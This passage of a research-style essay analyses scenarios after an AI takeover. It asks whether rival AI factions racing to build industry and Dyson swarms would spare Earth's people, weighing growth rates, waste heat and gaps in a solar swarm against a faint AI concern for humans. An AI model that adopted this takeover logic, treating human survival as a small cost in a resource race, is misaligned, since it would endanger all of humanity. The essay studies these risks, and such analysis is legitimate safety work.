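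Greenblatt's second condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be. It requires the loss to be a substantial fraction of a faction's resources, but any loss greater than the faction is willing to accept would outweigh a small motive. At one doubling a year, a faction that waited a month would lose about 3 percent of its final share. Few people would call that substantial, but it is roughly 30 million times what an AI with a one-in-a-billion concern for humans would give up.

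An early pause puts a faction even further behind when growth is accelerating. If both factions follow the same path, one a month behind the other, the lag stays at a month, but each month contains more growth than the last. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is within Forethought's range, a one-year doubling time shrinks to about three weeks after twelve doublings, in less than six years. The faction that began only 6 percent behind would by then be about 60 percent behind. It could avoid this if it could copy its rival's improvements, because the two would then speed up together.

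Christiano's guess of a month may not hold at every doubling time. He added under *But why would the AI kill us?* that views like MIRI's, which he finds implausible, would suggest hours or days. An industry that doubled every week could presumably build shelters much faster than one that doubled every year. If sparing people always took a quarter of a doubling time, the faction that spared them would fall 16 percent behind however fast industry grew. But some of the work would be harder to speed up. Moving billions of people into shelters without killing them might take weeks, no matter how good the factories were.

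### Other ways to pay for restraint

A faction might also spare Earth by giving something up instead of waiting. If it leaves a stretch of coast alone and so has 1 percent fewer factories, it will stay 1 percent behind no matter how long both sides keep growing. That is equivalent to a delay of five days at one doubling a year, or about two and a half hours at one doubling a week. After ten doublings, a site of that size would account for only about 0.001 percent of the faction's industry.

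Feeding and housing people takes resources continually, but the amount need not grow with the economy. Suppose it takes a tenth of a faction's output at the start and stays at that amount, while the faction reinvests everything else. The faction will end up 10 percent behind a rival that uses nothing on people, and no further, because the fixed amount soon becomes a trivial share of its growing output.

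If something slows a faction's growth in every round of building, the faction falls further behind with each round. A limit on waste heat might do this for as long as industry stayed on Earth. A faction that grew 1 percent more slowly than its rival would be 9 percent behind when the rival had completed the 13 doublings needed to reach the energy of the sunlight Earth absorbs. By the time the rival had completed the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's whole output, the slower faction would have completed 43.56 and be 26 percent behind. If it grew 10 percent more slowly, it would be 95 percent behind at that point. These results depend on the number of doublings, not on how long each one takes.

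In a race, keeping a fixed number of people in shelters would slow a faction much less than a lasting limit on its industry would. Competition would therefore push even a faction with some concern for humans away from preserving Earth and towards keeping people alive with as few resources as possible.

### When the loss would matter

If both factions stop building for a month, neither gains on the other. Together they lose no more than a single AI would, and even a slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for them to accept that loss. But each faction does better if it keeps building while the other stops.

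Suppose the doubling time is one year and people survive only if both factions wait. If both build or both wait, each faction will get 50 percent of everything within reach. If only one builds, it will get 51.4 percent, its rival will get 48.6 percent, and people will die. A faction will therefore build whatever it expects its rival to do, unless it values human survival at more than 1.4 percent of everything within reach. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both factions would prefer both waiting to both building, but neither has a reason to wait on its own.

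Secure borders would remove much of the pressure to hurry. If the factions had divided Earth between them and each could defend its half, a faction that paused for a month would fill its half with industry a month later than its rival and then be just as large. The pressure might return once they began to compete for something beyond Earth.

The rivals must also be close in size. At one doubling a year, a faction with a six-month lead is 41 percent larger than its rival, and it would still be 33 percent larger if it stopped growing for a month. Where the larger side can expect to win, this leader could pause and remain the likely winner, although its rival would have a little more time to catch up or attack.

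### Whether one faction would outgrow the other

The faster industry doubles, the more a faction loses by delaying, but the less likely two factions are to stay close. Suppose two factions began building 93 days apart, which is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. A gap in ability may not carry over to factories. If industry doubled once a year, the leader's would be 19 percent larger than its rival's. If it doubled every month, the leader's would be about eight times as large, and if it doubled every week, about 10,000 times.

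A leader that far ahead could stop for a month and still be nearly 500 times the size of its rival. The 95 percent loss in the table would decide the outcome only if the two had started within weeks of each other. With slower growth, a month's pause would cause a much smaller loss, but the two sides could remain rivals for years.

A faction might need to be only twice its rival's size to win, rather than thousands of times larger. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. With steady growth, a head start of one doubling time would make a faction twice its rival's size. Binder similarly points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as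 its rival.

People who expect very fast growth disagree about whether a lead in AI would become a lead in industry. Some argue that it would, because if progress ran 100 times faster than it does now, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of military development at today's pace, and the leader could be mass-producing advanced weapons while its rival was still converting its first factories.

Sceptics reply that improvements in AI software might level off before the factories had multiplied very far. A rival could then catch up in intelligence while most of the industrial growth was still years away. They also point to companies with rare equipment and knowledge, such as ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-placed AI. The leading AI might try to bribe ASML's staff, steal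 its designs or buy from its suppliers, but even a very capable AI could lose months reproducing what ASML already has.

After a takeover, a faction would be unlikely to let a company's property rights stop it. But another faction might control the factories it needed, which would be harder to overcome than a company's demand for payment. Scarce equipment could keep two factions evenly matched for longer than we would expect from simple arithmetic, or give one an early advantage if it started with most of the equipment.

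If Soares is right that a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, the race would end early, and Earth's future would depend on whether the winner had any wish to spare it. People would be more likely to still be alive by then, because industry would have doubled fewer times at full speed. Christiano's worry applies most strongly to a long contest between equals, in which neither side feels safe enough to slow down.

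### Whether anyone could hold growth back

Binder doubts that restraint would last among human governments, because "someone would say yes." If one American state banned the robots, another would get the factories and the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if those two countries agreed, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the technology, and the temptation would never go away.

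An economy that spends on anything but growth would also fall behind its rivals. If it reinvested half of its output and doubled every 20 months, rivals that reinvested everything would double every ten. Starting from the same size, those rivals would be twice as large after 20 months. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of what they produce to keep up.

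Binder's argument applies only partly to AI factions. He describes a choice to forgo an automated economy altogether, which would leave a country further behind every year. If it held out for ten years while another country doubled its industry every year, its own industry would end up about a thousand times smaller. At that rate, a faction that stopped for a month would fall 6 percent behind, so its rival would have much less to gain by refusing to stop. There might also be only two factions, each able to watch the other closely, whereas Binder's ban would have to hold in every country.

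A permanent limit on industry would be closer to the restraint he has in mind. A faction that broke it would gain more each time its industry doubled, and any faction left out of the agreement could start growing at any time. Two factions might agree to a month's pause and still fail to keep Earth habitable, if doing so required them to limit their industry for as long as their factories remained on the planet.

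## Whether industry would ruin Earth before it moved into space

Rival factions would have to start on Earth, where the machines, mines and cooling water already are, so the damage they did would depend on how soon they could leave. Earth might suffer little damage if they moved into space within a few years, but if they stayed until the planet could support no more industry, they would leave too late to save anyone living on it.

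In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that the by-products of rapid industrialisation on Earth could ruin the climate, and that this danger was more important and more plausible than that of a Dyson swarm. Soares had suggested that an AI would also burn the biosphere for fuel, which he estimated from memory would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano replied that this gain was negligible compared with what the AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

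### Counting the doublings

Today's energy use would have to double about forty-four times to match the Sun's total output. It would match all the sunlight Earth intercepts after thirteen doublings, and reach 1 percent of that sunlight after only six or seven.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reach the same totals and show how the time needed depends on the growth rate. At 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, the first thirteen doublings would take about 60 years. If industry doubled every year, they would take thirteen years.

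Waste heat would become a problem well before then. Earth's temperature settles at the point where the planet radiates as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to estimate the warming from industry:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + H/S)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is today's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), H is the waste heat and S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If all the new power came from fuel, the formula would give these results:

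| Doublings from today | Energy use compared with today | Eventual warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 °C |
| 3 | 8 times | 0.1 °C |
| 6.5 | 90 times (1% of intercepted sunlight) | 1 °C |
| 8 | 256 times | 3 °C |
| 9 | 512 times | 6 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11 °C |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 37 °C |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 65 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C of warming, Earth could start losing its water to space. An industry that doubled every year would take eight years to cause 3 °C of warming, and would pass all three thresholds little more than four years after that.

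Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans would boil after about fourteen doublings. Their formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would make this happen one doubling sooner. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that people would be unable to live on Earth long before then. Many machines could keep running at temperatures that would kill people, so heat might not drive industry off the planet until several doublings after it had become deadly.

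The formula treats the planet as a single point, and Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate the warming because it ignores other changes to the climate. It also gives the temperature Earth would eventually reach, which would take time because oceans warm slowly. If all the heat from thirteen one-year doublings spread evenly through the world's seawater, it would warm the water by only a little over 1 °C. An industry that grew fast enough might therefore leave before Earth had finished heating up. But the land and air would warm much sooner than the deep ocean.

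### Where the power comes from

Solar power would heat Earth much less than fuel would. Most of the light that hits a solar panel would have become heat anyway, so the panel adds heat only by reflecting less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even perfectly black panels would add at most about 30 percent of the heat that the same amount of nuclear power would. By their formula, covering the whole planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 °C.

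Fission, fusion and fossil fuels add all their energy to Earth as new heat, and so does power beamed down from space. To escape the heat limit, a faction that collected sunlight in orbit would also have to use the power there.

The drawback of solar power is that crops and forests need the same light. Suppose half of the sunlight reaches the ground and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity. Generating electricity equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts would then require panels over a tenth of the planet's surface, an area equal to about a third of its land. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. That is between eleven and twelve doublings, and reaching it would leave little room for anything else.

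A faction that preferred fusion would not soon run out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That would last nearly three million years if used at the rate at which Earth intercepts sunlight, so waste heat would limit fusion on Earth before fuel did. But the Sun gives off the same amount of energy in under twelve hours, so an industry that kept growing would eventually have reason to move into space.

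The faction could also cool Earth by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. This would let machines expand a little more, but it would take daylight from everything else, and the benefit would be temporary. Even if the faction blocked all the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, about thirteen doublings of fuel-powered industry would replace the lost heat.

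### Damage that could come before the heat

Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, while waste heat adds 0.04 watts. Industry would have to double about six times before its waste heat matched today's greenhouse warming. If it ran on fossil fuels, the gases would do far more harm than the heat in those early years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, coal, oil and gas could meet present energy demand for about a thousand years, but an industry that doubled every year would burn them all in nine or ten.

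Pollution depends on more than energy. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand over control of Earth and be dead by 2050. In this slower scenario, industries automate one after another until together they can sustain an economy without humans. Pollution, resource depletion or war then kills everyone.

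One commenter doubted that the slow process would have time to matter, because an AI that escaped human control would probably have technology that could kill everyone quickly. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within a decade, but he was also counting ones that would take until 2050. Another commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. If they saw it coming and agreed on what to do, they could presumably stop it. That is a good reply to the gradual scenario, but it doesn't apply after a takeover, because those people would have lost their power.

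A third commenter complained that the post never made a full case for its claims, and Critch's percentages are personal judgments. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) more cautiously present such outcomes as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The mechanism is still plausible, because factories that no longer need human workers or customers can keep running in air that people can't breathe.

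### Why smaller bodies are easier to use

Some industry may move into orbit even without a takeover. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. Orbital data centres could cost about the same as those on Earth if launch prices fell from roughly $1,500 to $100 per kilogram. Forethought expects them to provide little computing power before 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most of the computing power companies build in the 2030s. That forecast assumes AI does not transform the economy first.

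*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes moving computers into space as a thermal quarantine, since their heat would stay away from living things. But the data centres in Forethought's plans would use chips and panels made on Earth. To move the mines and factories too, a faction would need material from somewhere other than Earth.

Material is easier to remove from smaller bodies. Taking Earth apart completely, so that none of it fell back together, would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week, while Mercury would take about 78 minutes' worth. For bodies of the same density, the total energy rises with the fifth power of the radius but the mass rises only with the cube, so each kilogram of a larger body takes more energy to remove.

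| Body | Mass compared with Earth | Energy to free 1 kg from the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | under 0.2 megajoules |
| Moon | 0.012 | 3 megajoules |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 megajoules |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 megajoules |
| Earth | 1 | 63 megajoules |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,800 megajoules |
| Sun | 333,000 | 190,000 megajoules |

These figures suggest that after building its first factories on Earth, a faction would probably use the other bodies in roughly this order: the Moon and some asteroids, then Mercury, and much later the giant planets. Distance from Earth and from the Sun also matters. The Moon is only a few days away, Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight as Earth, and the asteroid belt gets much less. A faction that already had mines on Earth could use the ore without lifting it into space, so the table does not imply that Earth would come near the end of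 the order.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Machines on the planet would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to launch material into space. Factories would make the material into solar collectors, which would orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury, allowing the machines to launch more material and build more collectors.

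Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors would deliver a third of the sunlight reaching them as useful power, and that a tenth of this power would go into launching material. They also assumed that half of Mercury would be suitable for making collectors, and that turning the material into collectors and putting them in the right orbits would take five years. On these assumptions, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

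Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the collecting area would double about every seven months on average. The five-year wait makes growth that slow, because on the same figures a square metre of collector could gather enough energy in less than three days to launch the material for its replacement. With a one-year wait, the equation for construction delays that applies to factories on Earth would give a doubling roughly every two months.

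*Eternity in six hours* leaves out the serious problem of waste heat on Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the design, calculates that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000. If lifting the material produced as much heat as useful work, disassembling Mercury while keeping its surface below 2,000 kelvin would take more than 800 years.

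On the same assumptions, dismantling Earth would take more than 15,000 years. The comparison with a week of sunlight is misleading because putting that much energy through Earth in a week would vaporise the equipment. A faction in a hurry would therefore have good reason not to dismantle the whole planet. That would not help people much, since they depend on a thin layer at the surface, where the mining would start.

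The faction might not need all of Mercury either. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would weigh nearly 4 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but they thought a film 500 times thinner would work if struts supported it. Enough of that film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt. The struts and generators would add weight, perhaps a lot. Still, with a light design, the faction could build a swarm from a small part of Mercury, or from many asteroids, which would shed heat more easily because they are spread out.

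### Mining the Sun

The Sun contains more than 99 percent of the Solar System's mass, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would eventually mine it. Mining would also make the Sun burn its hydrogen more slowly. Proposed methods include drawing gas off the surface with strong magnetic fields and spinning the Sun faster until material comes away from its equator.

The faction would decide what to do with Earth long before it could mine the Sun on a large scale. Removing a kilogram from the Sun takes about 20,000 times as much energy as removing one from Mercury, and pulling the whole Sun apart would take as much energy as it now emits in tens of millions of years. Fusion could supply that energy much faster, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to lift about 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface. But the faction would first need an enormous number of reactors close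 to the Sun, and building them would require material from planets or asteroids and probably much of a Dyson swarm.

### How long the dangerous stage would last

A faction would probably start building in space early and keep building on Earth, since it could do both at once. The first square kilometre of solar panels in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury would supply about 3 gigawatts, compared with the 19,000 gigawatts the world uses now. Sending the equipment to build it would take only a small part of Earth's industry, and a faction with a rival might hurry to claim Mercury first.

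The effect on Earth then depends on how quickly industry in space catches up. Suppose industry on Earth doubles every year and industry on Mercury begins at the same moment with 3 gigawatts. At the average pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's design, Mercury would take about sixteen years to overtake Earth. After about ten years, Earth would be on course to become too hot for people if its industry ran on fuel. If industry on Mercury doubled every two months, it would overtake Earth in about three years. Energy use on Earth would by then be eight times today's level, and the waste heat would warm the planet by only about a tenth of a degree.

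The faster case requires factories in space that can make everything they need. If they still depended on Earth for computer chips, the faction could expand in space only by also expanding Earth's chip industry. The planet might then keep heating up for several more doublings, even if most of the mines and power stations were in space.

Once factories in space could grow as quickly as those on Earth, a faction would gain little by expanding here, because it could send its surplus machines into space instead. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, a little more than the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, though real rockets would use more. By then, heat would be making further growth on Earth harder, while space would still have room for industry to double about thirty more times.

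Even a faction with no reason to expand on Earth would have a reason to keep its existing factories running, because if it shut them down, it would lose their output while its rival kept its own. That loss would shrink to a billionth of the faction's total output only when its industry in space was a billion times the size of its industry on Earth, about thirty doublings after the two were equal. So a faction with only a faint concern for people would probably keep its factories on Earth running for most of the time it took to build a Dyson swarm.

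Rivals would be more likely to exploit Earth alongside space than to abandon it, so Earth would keep roughly as much industry as it had when space became the better place to build. If industry had doubled three times by then, people might survive the heat, though perhaps not the pollution. If it had doubled ten times, few people could live outside a shelter.

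## Solar collectors around the Sun that leave Earth its light

Even if Earth is still livable once industry has moved into space, a Dyson swarm could leave it in the dark. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would orbit at Mercury's distance, between Earth and the Sun. If the swarm doubled every seven months, its average pace in their plan, people on Earth would have lost less than 1 percent of their daylight by about four years before it was complete. They would lose half of their daylight in the last seven months.

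The obvious remedy is to leave a gap in the swarm. The gap would have to take up much more of the Sun's output than the one part in two billion that Earth receives, which is the figure Yudkowsky uses for the gap in his comparison with a billionaire.

### How large the gap must be

Earth is a disc with a radius r of 6,378 kilometres, at a distance d of 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius d, so Earth's share of it is

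πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the Sun were a point, a hole covering the same share of the swarm would be enough. But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its face, so the hole has to be wide enough for all of those rays.

The sizes that follow are fresh arithmetic from standard astronomical values, not published results. For collectors at a distance a from the Sun, the radius of the gap is

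R_Sun × (1 − a/d) + R_Earth × (a/d)

At Mercury's distance, the gap's radius would be 429,000 kilometres, making the gap more than twice as wide as the distance from Earth to the Moon. The gap would cover 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. With a hole of the size he gives, Earth would receive light from only a small spot on the Sun's face, and daylight would be about 30,000 times weaker than it is now.

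The gap also has to stay between Earth and the Sun as Earth moves. The If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that this is awkward, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. At Mercury's distance they complete an orbit in 88 days, so a hole in their formation would soon move out of line with Earth. Different collectors would have to get out of the way at different times.

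A simpler plan is to keep a band in the plane of Earth's orbit clear all year. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, this band would cover 0.7 percent of the sphere. The figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ that has appeared in online discussion is too small by a factor of about 170 because it was calculated as if the Sun were a point.

| Distance of collectors from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Gap that follows Earth | Band kept clear all year |
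|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| 0.72 (Venus) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06% |
| Just inside Earth's orbit | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004% |

Ordinary orbits can't leave the band empty, however, because every collector orbiting the Sun would keep crossing it. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) explains that an orbit tilted against a given plane must pass through that plane twice on every circuit.

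A collector could avoid this by not orbiting. If it were light enough, the pressure of sunlight would hold it up against the Sun's gravity, and it could float above or below the band. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, found that a swarm of floating reflectors could in principle stabilise itself if it formed a dense cloud around the star. It is unclear whether a cloud with a cleared band would do the same. The reflectors would also have to weigh no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fifth of the weight of the thin film that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

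### Recovering most of the light

Orbiting collectors could instead turn edge-on to the Sun while they crossed the gap. A collector that orbited in the same plane as Earth would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days. Most collectors would cross the gap much less often, and in an evenly spread swarm each would spend an average of about seven minutes a year edge-on. The swarm would lose 0.0014 percent of its power rather than 0.7 percent.

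Only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through the gap hits Earth. Collectors farther out could catch nearly all of this light without shading Earth, so the owner would permanently give up only the light that lands on Earth. These collectors would need several times the area of the gap, because sunlight is weaker farther from the Sun, but that is still less than a ten-thousandth of the area of the whole swarm.

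This could determine whether an AI with only a faint concern for people leaves Earth its sunlight. If it would give up no more than a billionth of its resources for them, it could spare the light that lands on Earth but not all the light that passes through the gap, which is about 14,000 times its limit. It would also have to build the outer collectors to catch the rest.

### Whether Earth would freeze or cook

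In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for collectors built around other stars. He expected an enclosed star to send out as much energy as before, but as infrared waste heat.

A complete swarm that radiated evenly in all directions would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as it blocked in sunlight. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C) for a Dyson sphere at 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Scaling that to Mercury's distance gives roughly 360 °C, which is too cool to glow visibly. The sky would be black, but the infrared would still warm the ground.

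Earth's temperature is harder to predict. Earth reflects 29 percent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared, which would warm it, but the greenhouse effect would weaken. Sunlight now passes through the air and heats the ground, whose own heat then has trouble escaping. The air would stop much of the incoming infrared before it reached the ground. If these were the only two changes, and the greenhouse effect disappeared entirely, Earth would average about 5 °C, compared with 15 °C now. Clouds and ice could change that by many degrees in either direction. Plants would die in the dark, but the oceans would probably not freeze solid.

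Earth would freeze if the collected energy went somewhere else. If the swarm's owner used a third of it to launch probes out of the Solar System, Earth's average temperature would be about −22 °C by the same estimate. If the collectors radiated all their heat away from Earth, the seas would start to freeze over within months.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement warns of the opposite danger, that infrared from the collectors would "cook Earth" unless somebody aimed it carefully. That is right for a swarm with a gap, because Earth would receive its normal sunlight and about the same amount again as infrared. Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat gives a warming of about 55 °C, more than enough for Earth to start losing its water. The warming would probably be smaller here, since the heat would arrive from above. But even with no greenhouse effect, a planet that absorbed twice as much energy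 as Earth does now would average about 30 °C.

| Swarm inside Earth's orbit | Daylight | Energy reaching Earth, compared with now | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, heat spread evenly | None | About the same | Dark and cold, but not frozen solid |
| No gap, heat aimed away from Earth | None | Almost none | Frozen |
| Gap, heat spread evenly | Normal | About double | Too hot for people |
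| Gap, heat aimed away from Earth | Normal | About the same | Much as now |

A gap by itself could therefore be worse for people than no gap. By the same formula, a swarm with a gap would already warm Earth by 3 °C when it covered only about 4 percent of the sphere, nearly five doublings before it was complete.

Each collector could protect Earth by pointing a shiny, poorly radiating surface at it and shedding heat in other directions. This would leave less room for radiators, so the collectors might run slightly hotter and less efficiently. Nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

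The owner could also put a screen near Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) describes a proposal for a 2,000-kilometre shade at the point between Earth and the Sun where their gravity lets a spacecraft keep pace with Earth. It would need thrusters to stay there, because the position is unstable and sunlight would push on the shade. A screen to block the swarm's infrared would have to be far larger, since a swarm at Mercury's distance would span about 46 degrees of our sky. At the same point, the screen would be about 1.3 million kilometres wide, with a hole in the middle for the Sun, but its area would be only 3 parts in 100,000 of the swarm's. A filter that let daylight through and reflected infrared could be much smaller if it sat closer to Earth.

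### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated how a swarm of solar panels would affect Earth's temperature, and concluded that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could both let life continue and stay cool enough for the panels to work well. Earth would still need some way to control its temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm of this kind would warm Earth by 140 °C, because the surrounding panels would add their heat to normal sunlight.

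Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere, capture 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Its panels would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Peters told pv magazine that the work rests on textbook energy-balance equations. Neither these figures nor the estimates in the table come from simulations of Earth's winds, oceans and clouds, so the temperatures could be well off.

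An AI without rivals might accept this design, but a faction in a race would have good reason not to. A collector at that distance receives about a thirtieth of the sunlight it would get at Mercury's distance, so the faction would need 30 times the area, or about five extra doublings, to intercept the same amount of light. Moving its swarm outward would put it much further behind than leaving a gap for Earth's light.

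### Lamps, mirrors and shelters

Earth needs sunlight mainly for warmth. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that wild plants, crops, plankton and solar panels together capture only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs. An AI could in principle let the collectors' waste heat warm the planet and provide light only where somebody needed it.

Suppose a superintelligence wanted only to supply the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. If crops turned 1 percent of the light they received into food, and lamps turned half of their electricity into light, the lamps would need 160,000 gigawatts of electricity. That is more than eight times the power humanity uses now, but about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth and one part in 2.4 trillion of the Sun's output.

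People could live like this. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) describes hypothetical inhabitants on the dark outer side of a solid sphere, who could keep a cycle of day and night with lamps or with pipes carrying light from the inside. But the lamps in this example would light only farms. Forests and plankton would die, and to save them the AI would have to light most of the planet, which would take nearly as much energy as leaving Earth its sunlight.

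Mirrors would not remove the need for a gap of this size. One participant in a forum discussion, *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, suggests that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably also redirect sunlight to it using few resources. That may be true, but *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) notes that no mirror or lens can make the Sun's surface look brighter than it is. To give Earth normal daylight, mirrors would have to fill as much of our sky as the Sun does, and the swarm would need an opening to let sunlight reach them.

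Shelters would need the same lamps to grow food, though the shelters would not have to be on Earth. If Earth were left in place, turning collectors aside for a few minutes a year might well be easier than building lamps over all the world's farmland.

### When the collectors have several owners

A single owner can keep the gap open by steering its own collectors. With several factions, each one's collectors cross the gap, and it stays open only if they all turn aside. A faction could block Earth's light without planning to, just by leaving its collectors facing the Sun.

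Suppose ten factions own equal parts of the swarm, evenly mixed, and nine of them turn their collectors aside and aim their heat away from Earth. If the tenth does neither, Earth loses 10 percent of its sunlight but gets about the same amount of energy back as infrared. Days would be dimmer, but the temperature might not change much. If five factions did neither, daylight would fall by half, which many plants could survive. A faction that turned its collectors aside but didn't aim its heat away from Earth would do more damage to the climate than one that did neither.

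A faction gains very little by refusing to turn its collectors aside. If one of two equal factions turns them aside and the other doesn't, the first has 49.9997 percent of the power instead of 50. The difference compounds while the swarm grows, but a faction doesn't need to turn its collectors aside until the swarm is large enough to dim Earth noticeably. If it did so throughout the swarm's last seven doublings, it would finish less than 0.01 percent behind.

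That loss is trivial in a contest for the Sun, but still thousands of times more than an AI with a one-in-a-billion concern for people would accept. The outer collectors might not help either, because the light one faction lets through the gap goes to whoever owns the collectors behind it. A rival there could catch nearly all of that light and still leave Earth its daylight, so the first faction would in effect be giving energy to its rival. The factions could avoid this by sharing the outer collectors in proportion to their holdings.

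Crowding would make unshaded places more valuable. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023) estimates that small collectors on random orbits capture a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the star's light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere. If their total area equals the sphere's, they capture 63 percent, because many are shaded by others. With three times that area, they capture 95 percent, and a new collector in an ordinary place gets only a twentieth of full sunlight. A floating collector held in the gap left for Earth's light would get full sunlight. A faction might be tempted to put some there, though all the light in the gap would add only 0.003 percent to the supply of a faction that owned half the Sun's output.

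The factions would need some agreement about orbits whether or not they left Earth its light. Lacki calculates that a full swarm with random orbits and no guidance would destroy itself within about a year, because its parts would collide and the fragments would smash others. Orbits of the same size around the Sun always cross, so collectors at the same distance must pass between one another, and each needs propulsion and navigation to keep its place. Rivals could reduce the danger by placing their swarms at different distances from the Sun, but the inner swarm would then shade the outer one. If they shared a traffic system instead, they could add a rule to keep the gap for Earth's light open, and any faction could check from near Earth whether the others obeyed it.

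This makes the gap easier to agree on than a limit on industry, but somebody still has to ask for it. *On Eating the Sun* distinguishes a coordinated regime, which acts like a single agent even if it has many members, from an uncoordinated one, and suggests that a coordinated regime might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. In the forum discussion of the MIRI essay, one participant doubted that quadrillions of AIs could coordinate well enough to take everything from humans. Another expected large groups of AIs to share aims and behave much like one large AI. Poor coordination might also prevent an agreement on the gap, while AIs that act together could agree to keep it open or, just as easily, to close it.

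A single faction that cared about people could light Earth with its own lamps and put up a screen to block the extra heat. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about a billionth of the energy supply of a faction that owned half the swarm, or somewhat more if the lamps were inefficient. Its rivals would not have to move or turn any of their collectors, but they would have to leave the lamps, the screen and Earth alone.

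## A race to other stars, and what it leaves at home

After dividing up the Sun's light, factions could still compete for other stars. Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ are within reach, and nobody owns any of them. A faction would have to build and power its first probes from what it held in the Solar System, and it might also want the light and rock that people depend on. An agreement to keep sunlight flowing to Earth could fail if honouring it meant losing a galaxy.

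### How a frontier selects for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how such a race would affect its participants. He wanted conclusions that depended as little as possible on what the settlers were like at the start.

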